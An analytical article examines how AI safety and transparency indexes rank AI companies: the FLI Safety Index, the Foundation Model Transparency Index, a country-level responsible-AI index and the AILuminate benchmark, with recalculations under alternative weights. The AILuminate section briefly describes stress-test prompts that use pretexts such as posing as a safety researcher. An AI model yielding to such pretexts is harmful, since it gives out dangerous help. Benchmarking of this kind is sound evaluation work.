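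A fall of 0.03 is hard to attribute to anything OpenAI did. Robert Trager, a governance researcher at Oxford, joined the panel for the summer edition, and the institute added two indicators. Seven of the eight companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in the second. Their conduct may have worsened, or the panel may have become a little stricter. The institute argues that their conduct did worsen in one respect, because they weakened their promises to pause development. A stricter panel would lower the grades without necessarily changing the companies' order.

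A company's change in rank between editions also depends on how other companies score. Axios reported that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth between the winter and summer editions, and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. In the winter, only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth. Meta's score rose by 0.22, but it would have come fourth in the summer even with its winter score of 1.10, because the companies just above it in the winter had all dropped below 0.9. xAI's fall reflects a larger change in its own score, which dropped by 0.52 points. For the first time since the index began, xAI also did not return the survey.

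### Changing the weights of the domains

Someone buying a chatbot for customers may care far more about Current Harms than Existential Safety, while someone worried about human extinction may have the opposite priorities. The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so the table below converts them to grade points and averages them.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters |
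|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 |
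| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 |

The letter grades are less precise than the scores behind them. Each average in the last column is 0.06 to 0.31 points below the company's published score, which suggests that the institute rounds the domain grades down too. If it rounded to the nearest letter, some averages would probably be too high. A C+ in a domain therefore probably covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F those from 0 to just under 0.7.

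The loss of precision reverses the order of one pair of companies. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 in the published scores but behind it by 0.11 in the averages of letters. Their letters differ only in Governance & Accountability, where Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F, so Z.ai must have scored slightly higher in domains where the two share a letter.

That one difference in letters is open to argument. The reviewers noted a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower at Alibaba Cloud. They had little evidence about Z.ai, and each had to decide whether to count a lack of evidence as a failure. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

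Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would remain the top three under any set of domain weights. Each has a higher letter grade than Meta and the five companies below Meta in all six domains, and a higher letter means a higher score however the scores are rounded.

The order within the top three is a little less certain. Anthropic's letter grade is equal to or higher than OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is equal to or higher than Google DeepMind's. But the Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment and Anthropic leads in the other five domains. OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment must be less than 0.4 points, because both companies have a C+. For OpenAI to rank first overall, Risk Assessment would need at least 57% of the total weight, with the other five domains sharing the rest equally. It now has about 17%.

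A reader who cares only about catastrophic risk, though, might give Risk Assessment and Existential Safety half the weight each, which would leave first place undecided. OpenAI leads in one of these domains and Anthropic in the other, but the two companies share a letter in each, so nobody outside the institute can tell which lead is larger. Readers also can't settle every comparison between OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the published letters, because those companies share a letter in Current Harms and in Information Sharing, and Google DeepMind could be slightly ahead in either.

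Fourth place depends on how much weight a user gives to Current Harms, the domain that covers the behaviour of models already in use. Meta is ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but has a D- in this domain, while they each have a C-. If the other five domains keep equal weights, Meta drops below both companies once the weight of Current Harms passes a threshold somewhere between 38% and 49% of the total. The threshold can't be given more precisely because the letter grades don't show the exact scores. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers could reasonably give the domain that much weight.

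None of these tests varies the weights given to indicators within a domain. The institute concedes that there is a tension between letting experts use their own judgement and keeping the panel consistent. Each reviewer's letter grade for Current Harms combines nine indicators, and the institute doesn't publish scores for individual indicators, so outsiders can't work out how different weights would have changed the grade.

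### The domain that moves xAI

Leaving out one domain at a time shows how much the ranking depends on each one. When the letter grades are averaged, the first four companies keep their places whichever domain is left out. Dropping Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety or Information Sharing doesn't change the lower places either. Dropping Governance & Accountability puts Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in a tie, and dropping Current Harms moves xAI from seventh place to fifth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

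The published overall scores allow a stricter check of that result. xAI's six domain scores must add up to about 3.9 (six times 0.65), and its F in Current Harms means a score between 0 and 0.7. Without that domain, its average is therefore between 0.64 and 0.78. The same reasoning gives 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. So xAI certainly comes fifth if its unpublished score in Current Harms is below about 0.3, but it may stay behind one or both of the others if that score is near the top of the F range. A very low score is plausible, because the reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok models had produced sexual images of children and undressed people in photographs.

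An index meant only to judge companies' policies and plans could leave out Current Harms, but hardly anyone would defend dropping it from a general safety index, because it is the domain that deals most with what models do. On policies and plans alone, xAI has an advantage over the two Chinese companies because it has published a safety framework and they have not.

Current Harms is also the domain whose content changed. It had seven indicators in the winter edition, and for the summer edition the Future of Life Institute added one on major safety incidents and companies' responses to them, and another on military use. The institute's summary of the winter edition gives Meta and DeepSeek a D+ in this domain, and both now have a D-. Alibaba Cloud rose from D+ to C-, and Z.ai from D to C-. These are the largest grade changes in the domain, and they helped to change the order of the lower-ranked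 companies.

The new indicators may have contributed. One reviewer of Meta mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, which falls under the incidents indicator. But the companies had also released new models since the winter, and the scores can't be recalculated without the two new indicators because there are no separate indicator scores. The reviewers also applied the military indicator unevenly. According to the Future of Life Institute, they explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic still came first in the domain, despite any penalty for this work.

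### Which companies are in the index

The institute aims to include the companies with the most capable models. For the summer edition, it used the 11 April 2026 leaderboard of Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier models, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable at the time, but the institute kept the company for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. After the selection date, DeepSeek released a new model, V4, which is listed as its flagship in the sheets the reviewers used for grading.

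A different selection rule could easily have changed the list. Without the exception for DeepSeek, the index would have covered eight companies. Mistral is the only European company, so a rule based on capability alone might have excluded it too. Without these two companies, xAI would have ranked last of seven instead of seventh of nine.

Its score would still have been 0.65, because the reviewers grade each company against a fixed standard. Under absolute grading, adding or removing a company moves those ranked below it down or up one place. It cannot reverse the order of two companies that stay, unlike G's arrival in the first section, which reversed E and F. This fits the history of the Safety Index, which has grown from six companies in 2024 to nine. When Mistral entered in last place, no other company's position changed as a result.

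A company's rank can still sound better or worse than its score. NDTV pointed out that Mistral and the three Chinese companies, which all offer open models, came in the bottom half. (Its article put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the institute's table has Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.) If only those four were ranked, Z.ai, which got a D-, would come first by 0.01 and could advertise itself as the safest developer of open models in the index.

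How well absolute grading protects a company's grade from the choice of other companies also depends on how strictly the reviewers followed the standard. They saw all nine companies side by side on the grading sheets, and some of their remarks are comparisons. For instance, Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than they had expected, and the institute praises Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers. People marking essays tend to be kinder to an average one when the others are bad. If the reviewers did the same, adding Mistral may have raised other companies' grades slightly. The institute could test this by asking a few reviewers to grade one company alone.

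### What the confidential grades hide

The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, since some reviewers work in a small field and may need those companies' cooperation. But it prevents outsiders from calculating how much the reviewers disagreed, and therefore how much the ranking depends on who was on the panel.

Small changes in reviewers' grades can alter a company's rank or overall letter grade. If four reviewers graded a domain and one raised a company's grade from C to C+, the company's domain score would rise by 0.3/4 and its overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.0125. This is more than the published gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Two such changes in OpenAI's favour would add 0.025 to its overall score, enough to restore its C+.

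For larger gaps, how far the order can be trusted depends on how much the reviewers disagree. Suppose their estimates of the gap between two companies in a domain have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or about two steps on the letter scale. With four reviewers in each of the six domains and independent errors, the standard error of the difference in overall scores is 0.6/√4/√6, or about 0.12. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would then be about three standard errors, and OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind a little over two. But the 0.6 is an assumption, and a reviewer who admires a company in one domain probably admires it in others, so the errors would not be independent and the true uncertainty would be larger.

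With each reviewer's grades, an analyst could replace these assumptions with evidence. The most direct test would be to leave out each reviewer in turn and rank the companies again. If Anthropic came first all seven times, its position would not depend on any single reviewer. An analyst could also check whether some reviewers are harsher than others, which affects letter grades more than ranks. Each company could then be given a range of ranks that reflects the reviewers' disagreement.

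### An index with a published audit

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) have published tests of this kind for another AI index. *Global Index on Responsible AI* ranks 135 countries by how well they govern AI from the standpoint of human rights. It assesses governments, so its results don't show which developer is safest, but like the Safety Index it combines dozens of dissimilar indicators.

The index score combines three pillars: AI policy, meaning government rules and initiatives (60%), the engagement of civil society organisations (10%), and enabling conditions such as the rule of law (30%). In the first edition, members of the core team set the weights by dividing 100 points among the pillars, and the second edition follows the same logic. A final penalty lowers the score by 4% to 10% if the government uses AI systems that the index classes as an unacceptable risk.

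Most of the policy indicators have fixed limits, but the index rescales data from outside sources between the worst country and the best, so a country's score depends partly on which other countries are included. With 135 countries, adding one more should usually have little effect unless it sets a new minimum or maximum.

The audit uses a tool developed by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Adeleke and colleagues describe it as independent, although Daniela Benavente, one of the index's seven authors, helped write the guide to the tool.

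The auditors first compared the ranking with and without estimates for missing values. Most countries barely moved, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each shifted by ten places or more. The auditors concede that the estimation method may have influenced these two countries' results more than their actual policies did.

The auditors then checked whether the indicators belong together. Including two indicators that rise and fall almost together counts the same thing twice, and an indicator unrelated to the others may not belong in the group. The fairness and non-discrimination indicator had a correlation of 0.93 with the part of the index it feeds into, compared with 0.70 for the environmental impact indicator. A statistician might have lowered the weight of the fairness indicator and raised that of the environmental one, but the team kept equal weights because they are simpler to explain.

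The auditors' main step was to rebuild the index in 47 ways. For 42 of these versions, they combined seven methods of putting indicators on a common scale with three sets of weights (official, equal, and random within limits) and two kinds of average. The other five used ranks or head-to-head comparisons instead of scores. In a Borda count, for example, the best of 135 countries on an indicator gets 134 points, the next gets 133, and so on down to zero.

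The choice of average turned out to matter most. An arithmetic average lets a strength make up for a weakness, so a country with 80 on one pillar and 20 on another averages 50, the same as a country with 50 on both. A geometric average multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives 40 for the unbalanced country and 50 for the balanced one. A single zero would reduce the whole result to zero, so the auditors added 50 to each pillar score before averaging and subtracted 50 from the result. The unbalanced country then gets about 45.

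The auditors recorded the range of places that each country occupied across the 47 rankings and compared the versions to find out which choices had caused the movement. Changing the scale made little difference as long as the average stayed arithmetic. Changing the weights had a larger effect, especially a switch to equal weights, which raises civil society from 10% of the score to a third. Geometric averages moved countries the most, especially when combined with equal weights. Leaving out single indicators had little effect. Even removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved countries by a total of 34 places, or a quarter of a place per country on average.

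The published ranges show a firm top and a loose middle. Norway came first in every version used for them, and Italy, officially second, was never lower than third. Others moved much further:

| Country | Official rank | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| Latvia | 9 | 8–23 |
| Switzerland | 19 | 7–19 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

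Switzerland's official rank is the worst in its range, and China's is nearly the best in its own. The official list alone does not show that the chosen method favours China and disadvantages Switzerland. Six countries stay in the top ten under every version of the ranking, and another eight are in it under some versions, so 14 countries could place in the top ten (calculated from the published ranges).

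These ranges probably understate how much the ranking depends on method. They use only the 15 of 47 versions with linear scaling and arithmetic averages, and the auditors discarded each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that this makes the ranges easier to interpret and keeps them consistent with the chosen method. But the 15 versions exclude geometric averages and the Copeland rule, which compares countries head to head, and the audit found that these changed the official ranking most. The auditors also call the ranges confidence intervals, although they have no probability attached. Unlike a rank confidence set, the ranges show how ranks vary with the method.

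### How much of an audit the Safety Index allows

The summer report on the Safety Index discusses the limits of public evidence and the influence of the panellists' backgrounds, and it reproduces the grading sheets and the survey at length. It does not include alternative weights, ranges of ranks or a measure of disagreement among reviewers. Readers can therefore check the facts the reviewers saw much more easily than how the reviewers used those facts.

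Some of the audit's tests can be run on the domain letter grades, such as weighting each domain by its number of indicators. Information Sharing then counts for 10/37 of the total and Safety Frameworks for 4/37. The companies rank in the same order as under equal domain weights, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the first four places and Alibaba Cloud just ahead of Z.ai.

A plain geometric average would tie the six companies below Google DeepMind at zero, because they all have an F in Existential Safety, which counts as zero. Adding half the length of the scale (2.15 points) before averaging and subtracting it afterwards, as the auditors of the Global Index did with 50 points, again gives the same order. The choice of average therefore matters less for these nine companies than for the 135 countries, because the leading companies are ahead in nearly every domain, whereas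 many countries score high on one pillar and low on another.

The rest of an audit would need data that only the institute has, but the institute could publish the results without identifying any reviewer. It could give the domain scores as numbers and state how many people graded each domain. It could also recalculate the ranking with one reviewer left out at a time and report the highest and lowest place each company reached. This might well show that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are tied for fifth place.

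## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: a higher bar and a different field of companies

In the Safety Index, seven reviewers judge how good a company's practices are. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much a company tells the public about those practices. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots and many other products run. A team from Stanford and other American universities checks each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the company's score is the number it meets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covers 13 companies.

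The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, mainly data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and the 36 downstream indicators cover its distribution and use. Every indicator counts equally, so about a third of the score depends on inputs that have little direct bearing on whether a chatbot will help with a crime. A company also earns the point for risk evaluation by publishing its results, even if they are bad. A high score is therefore evidence of openness and only indirect evidence of safety.

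Two researchers independently score every company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other 138 cases by discussion. They disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, and some companies next to each other in the ranking are only a point or two apart. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points, going from 47 to 66, and finished third. Its provisional score was one point higher than Anthropic's final score.

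### What earns the point

Each indicator has a threshold for how much disclosure earns the point. Until 2025, a company could earn the point for describing its model's capabilities by clearly describing several of them, even if the list was incomplete. Wan and colleagues concluded that this rewarded statements too broad to be useful, such as "text generation". The new indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the company optimised during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Seven of the 13 companies met it. Others listed things their models could do without saying which of them they had trained for, and would probably have passed under the old wording.

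Some of the changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, not all of them. They can also earn some points by stating that they lack the information and naming whoever has it. This seems to help companies that sell to other businesses, such as the American company Writer. Writer earned all five points for usage data, although Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. At least one of Writer's points was probably for explaining that its customers hold the data.

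*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the index, said that later versions would adjust the indicators as the field changed. By 2025 there was good reason to do so. The old list did not cover synthetic training data or the protocols that let AI agents work with other software, and it had no clear standard for judging whether outsiders could reproduce a test. Keeping it would have meant measuring the same things each year as they became less important.

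Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 36 came from rewording, splitting or merging old ones, and 55 are new. So a company that disclosed exactly as much in 2025 as in 2024 could easily have got a different score.

### Three editions, three ways of gathering information

| Edition | Companies | Average | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The team searched public documents |
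| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies wrote reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies wrote reports, and the team searched for the other six |

The team has scored six companies every time. Their order in 2025 was close to the reverse of their order in 2023:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
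| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last and OpenAI from second to second-to-last. Spearman's rho between the two years' orders is −0.66 (calculated from the table). The new indicators can't fully explain the change, because rho is 0.26 both between 2023 and 2024, when the indicators stayed the same, and between 2024 and 2025, when most of them changed. AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first before the revision, while Meta fell from second place to last when the indicators were revised.

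Between the first two editions, the team changed how it got its information. Bommasani et al. (2025) report in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise from 37 to 58. The improvement was real in the sense that the public learned this information. But it shows how companies respond to a questionnaire from Stanford, and some may have been willing to answer a year earlier.

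A search can also miss what a company has published. For the six companies without their own reports in 2025, the team searched both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. The 2023 edition relied on the researchers' own search, so some of the information it counted as undisclosed may have been published but missed.

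Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the university's announcement of the third edition, reports a fall in the average from 58 to 40 while noting that the criteria had changed. (The exact 2025 average is 40.69.) The claim of a decline also appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Most of the fall, however, comes from a change in the companies covered. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of 6 points. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5 and pulled the overall figure down to 41. The five companies that left had averaged about 63. (These figures are calculated from the published scores and year-on-year changes.)

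Even the drop of 6 points has several causes. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18. The seven companies that wrote reports in both years fell by only about 2 points on average, from 56 to 54, under indicators that were mostly stricter. Some of those seven changed far more than the average, with IBM gaining 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

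According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%. Declining to answer questions about transparency arguably makes a company less transparent, so the missing reports should not be treated as only a change of method.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from indicators that the revision left unchanged. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither company disclosed this for its 2025 model. Meta reported the type of chip it had used for training but no longer reported how many. Wan and colleagues give these as examples and do not report how each company's total changed across the nine unchanged indicators. Readers could calculate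 this because the team publishes scores for individual indicators, as Stanford HAI explains for the 2024 edition. Nine indicators would be too few for a ranking, but they would show whether Meta fell mostly because it disclosed less.

### Who leads which pool

The top three overall are IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. None of them belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety whose members include several of the largest developers. Among the five members in the index, Anthropic leads with 46. (One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the published average of 40.69 requires 46 and 31.)

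| Pool | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 companies | IBM (95) | Writer (72) |
| Flagship model with open weights (5) | IBM (95) | AI21 Labs (66) |
| Flagship model with closed weights (8) | Writer (72) | Anthropic (46) |
| Mainly sells to businesses (4) | IBM (95) | Writer (72) |
| Serves businesses and consumers (7) | Anthropic (46) | Google (41) |
| Mainly serves consumers (2) | Meta (31) | Midjourney (14) |
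| Frontier Model Forum (5) | Anthropic (46) | Google (41) |
| Headquarters outside the United States (4) | AI21 Labs (66) | DeepSeek (32) |

Five companies come first in at least one of these pools. Meta ranks ninth of 13 overall and last in the Forum, but it leads the companies that mainly serve consumers because the only other one is Midjourney. As in the Safety Index, scoring is absolute, so each company's score is the same in every pool.

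One argument for comparing Forum members only with each other is that they may have more to lose from disclosure than other companies do. Google told the team that disclosing how much computing power it had used could reveal its methods to competitors and help bad actors. IBM has less at stake, since it puts the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues reply that such incentives may explain why scores are low but not why they vary so much. IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and Wan and colleagues attribute this gap to the companies' own choices. IBM's full marks show that a company can disclose all this about a small model, but they are weaker evidence that Google could do the same for Gemini without much harm.

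The paper also compares group averages, which depend heavily on a few companies. Developers with open weights average 50 and those with closed weights 35 (calculated from the totals, like the other group figures here). The open average is higher only because of IBM and AI21 Labs; the other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30. The closed group also has the higher median, 37 to 32.

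The gap between business models is larger. Companies that mainly sell to businesses average 68, those that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two consumer companies average 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. However, all four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, while only Google and OpenAI did so among the seven that serve both markets. Those two average 38, so the gap is smaller, but still present, among companies that wrote their own reports.

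Companies that wrote their own reports average 54, and the six others average 25. One reason may be that a company can disclose information no search would have found. Another may be that secretive companies are less likely to agree to write a report. To separate these explanations, the paper looks at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports earned 4.6 of these points on average, and the others 3.5. This gap suggests the second explanation is partly right, but the gap is proportionally much smaller than the one in total scores, so writing the report probably matters too. Anthropic leads the Forum even though it is the only one of the five that left the initial report to the team.

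The ranking also changes if a reader interested in safety counts only the ten indicators on risks and on the measures taken to reduce them in the model. IBM still leads with 9 points, but Anthropic and OpenAI tie for second with 7, followed by AI21 Labs with 6 and Amazon with 5. Writer, second overall, drops to sixth with 4. These counts are calculated from the percentages the paper gives for each group of indicators.

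### Anthropic and OpenAI, indicator by indicator

If the same reader adds the seven indicators on monitoring a model after its release, OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic, 12 points to 11. This is surprising because Anthropic leads 46 to 35 overall and comes very close to matching or beating OpenAI on every indicator.

Anthropic and OpenAI get the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Of the other 15, Anthropic earns 13 and OpenAI two. OpenAI earns one for its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic also has a bug bounty but does not disclose its key terms. OpenAI earns the other for data retention and deletion, where Anthropic leaves it unclear how a deletion request affects data already in use for training. The bug bounty is one of the seven monitoring indicators, which puts OpenAI ahead on that selection.

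The order of Anthropic and OpenAI hardly depends on how the indicators are weighted. Anthropic earns 13 points that OpenAI misses, and OpenAI earns two that Anthropic misses. To put OpenAI first, each of its two indicators would need to count more than six and a half times as much as each of Anthropic's 13, which few people would defend. The same totals, 46 and 35, would be less secure if Anthropic had earned 40 points that OpenAI missed and OpenAI 29 that Anthropic missed, because giving those 29 one and a half times the weight of the rest would put OpenAI first. Google's lead over Amazon, 41 to 39, is much less secure than Anthropic's over OpenAI. Google earns ten points that Amazon misses and Amazon earns eight that Google misses, so giving Amazon's eight more than 1.25 times the weight of the rest reverses the order.

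IBM's position is stronger still. The paper gives the share of indicators on which each pair of companies gets the same result, and together with the totals this shows that IBM strictly dominates nine of the other 12 companies. The exceptions are Anthropic and Writer, which each earn two points that IBM misses, and AI21 Labs, which earns one. No positive weights could put Google, OpenAI or any of the other seven ahead of IBM. (Stanford's AI institutes have partnerships with IBM and Google, which the authors disclose and say did not affect the scores.)

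Dominance can disappear when indicators are added or thresholds change. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic on some subjects outside the index, such as the effects of its products on users' mental health. Adding an indicator for that subject could give OpenAI a third point that Anthropic lacks, while a looser threshold for the bug bounty would reduce the current two to one. In 2023, when the index used a different list of indicators, OpenAI outscored Anthropic by 48 to 36.

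### The same companies in the Safety Index

Eight companies appear both in this index and in the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index for summer 2026:

| Company | Transparency score, 2025 | Rank of 8 | Safety score, 2026 | Rank of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 |
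| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.87 | 5 |
| Mistral | 18 | 7 | 0.33 | 8 |
| xAI | 14 | 8 | 0.65 | 6 |

Anthropic is first in both, and the same three companies take the top three places. Spearman's rho, calculated from the full scores, is 0.79. DeepSeek accounts for half of the squared differences in rank, and without it rho rises to 0.93.

DeepSeek's scores show how much the two indexes differ in what they measure. On the Transparency Index, it earned three of the four points for basic information about the model and ranked third for transparency about computing power, behind IBM and Writer. But it got one of five points on risks and none on monitoring after release. Researchers can learn a good deal about how DeepSeek built its model, but the Safety Index's reviewers, who were looking for risk assessments and safety frameworks, found little to give it credit for.

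The dates also differ. The transparency scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, while the Safety Index used evidence up to June 2026. This gap seems to matter less than one might expect. The winter 2025 edition of the Safety Index, which was closer in time but did not include Mistral, shares seven companies with the transparency index. For those seven, the transparency scores have a rho of 0.71 with the winter edition and 0.75 with the summer edition.

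Agreement between the two indexes supports Anthropic's first place less strongly than agreement between two separate safety tests would. One of the Safety Index's six domains is information sharing, and its reviewers also rely on published documents in the other five. A company that discloses more gives reviewers more to credit, so the two indexes' results would correlate somewhat even if openness were unrelated to safety.

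Anthropic's first place on both indexes also depends on comparing only the companies they share. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all scored higher than Anthropic on transparency, but the Safety Index leaves them out because it selects companies mainly by how capable their models are. Z.ai is in the Safety Index but not the Transparency Index, because it did not respond when Wan and colleagues contacted it under the name Zhipu AI. The Safety Index's reviewers have never graded IBM, so we don't know how it would score.

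## AILuminate and government model tests: safety judged against a reference system

The Safety Index and the Transparency Index score companies against fixed standards, so adding a company can't change the others' scores. AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots, instead bases most of its grades on how a chatbot's failure rate compares with a reference system's, so a grade can change even if the chatbot doesn't. The US government has also judged Chinese AI models against reference systems, but it chose very different ones.

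### From 12,000 prompts to a grade

MLCommons, an industry association, launched AILuminate in December 2024. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test covering 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, privacy, and medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. MLCommons sends each chatbot 1,000 prompts in each category. Some are blunt requests, and others use a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Each conversation ends after one answer, and the test doesn't include attacks by experts who adapt their prompts to the chatbot's answers.

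The 12,000 official prompts are secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Developers can practise on another 12,000 from the same pool. The secrecy is incomplete, because the official prompts reach a company's own servers when MLCommons tests a model there.

A group of AI models then judges whether each answer violates MLCommons' written standard. MLCommons doesn't disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, since a developer with the same judges could use them to filter out bad answers. The chatbot's score is the percentage of its answers that the judges count as violations. A chatbot that refused every request could get a perfect score, because the test doesn't measure usefulness. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges this but calls such a system an outlier.

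MLCommons grades a chatbot by the ratio of its score to the reference system's score, except for the top grade, which does not depend on the reference system.

| Grade | Requirement | If the reference's rate is 2.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Violations in at most 0.1% of answers | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference's rate | 1.0% or less |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | Above 1.0% and below 3.0% |
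| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | From 3.0% to just under 6.0% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6.0% or more |

Ghosh and colleagues give these boundaries. The website has the same numbers but different wording for exact ties, requiring "less than" half the reference's violations for a Very Good. In June 2026, MLCommons still used this scale and labelled the safety test v1.0, although its FAQ describes a v1.1 that covers English and French.

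### Two small open models as the yardstick

MLCommons builds the reference from systems it calls accessible, meaning models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It takes the two that do best on the test and sets the reference at the higher of their violation rates, both overall and for each hazard. At least two accessible systems therefore always get a grade of Good or better.

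MLCommons does not name the two systems in its paper or on its results pages, but the English grades identify one of them. Of the accessible systems, only the best can have a lower rate than the reference. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, got a grade of Very Good, so it must be that system if MLCommons followed its own rule. The other would have a ratio of exactly 1 and a grade of Good, which fits three small open systems in the table, from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

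Using the best accessible system, Gemma, as the reference instead of the second best would have been just as easy to defend. Gemma's rate was at most half the reference's, so every chatbot's ratio would have at least doubled. Gemma would have dropped to Good, and the other reference system from Good to Fair or Poor.

The next table shows how much the reference can matter for a hypothetical chatbot with violations in 108 of 12,000 answers (0.9%).

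| Reference's rate | Ratio | Chatbot's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.45 | Very Good |
| 1.6% | 0.56 | Good |
| 0.5% | 1.8 | Fair |
| 0.25% | 3.6 | Poor |

A new reference system can change which chatbots count as top performers, but it can't reverse the order of two chatbots tested at the same time.

Comparing grades from different years can put chatbots in the wrong order, though. The chatbot that earned a Very Good with a 0.9% failure rate would look better than a later one with a 0.6% failure rate that got only a Good because the reference had improved to 1.0%. MLCommons tries to prevent this by attaching every score to a version of the test and requiring publishers to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

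### Why the standard moves

Ghosh and colleagues wanted a single grade that people without technical training could use to decide whether to buy or release a system. Peter Mattson, one of the project's three chairs, described the grades in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) as "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". A violation rate of 0.9% means little to a buyer who doesn't know whether any chatbot does better. The reference system shows what current technology can achieve, and because it is small and open, most companies could run a model that meets the same standard. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard for everyone.

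The main objection is that a chatbot can be as good as its rivals and still be dangerous. MLCommons warns that a Good rating does not mean a system is free of risk. But in its FAQ, it calls a Good rating "competitive" in one answer and the "minimum acceptable level of safety" in the next. Whether a chatbot is acceptably safe should depend on how much harm its answers could do, not on how it compares with other chatbots.

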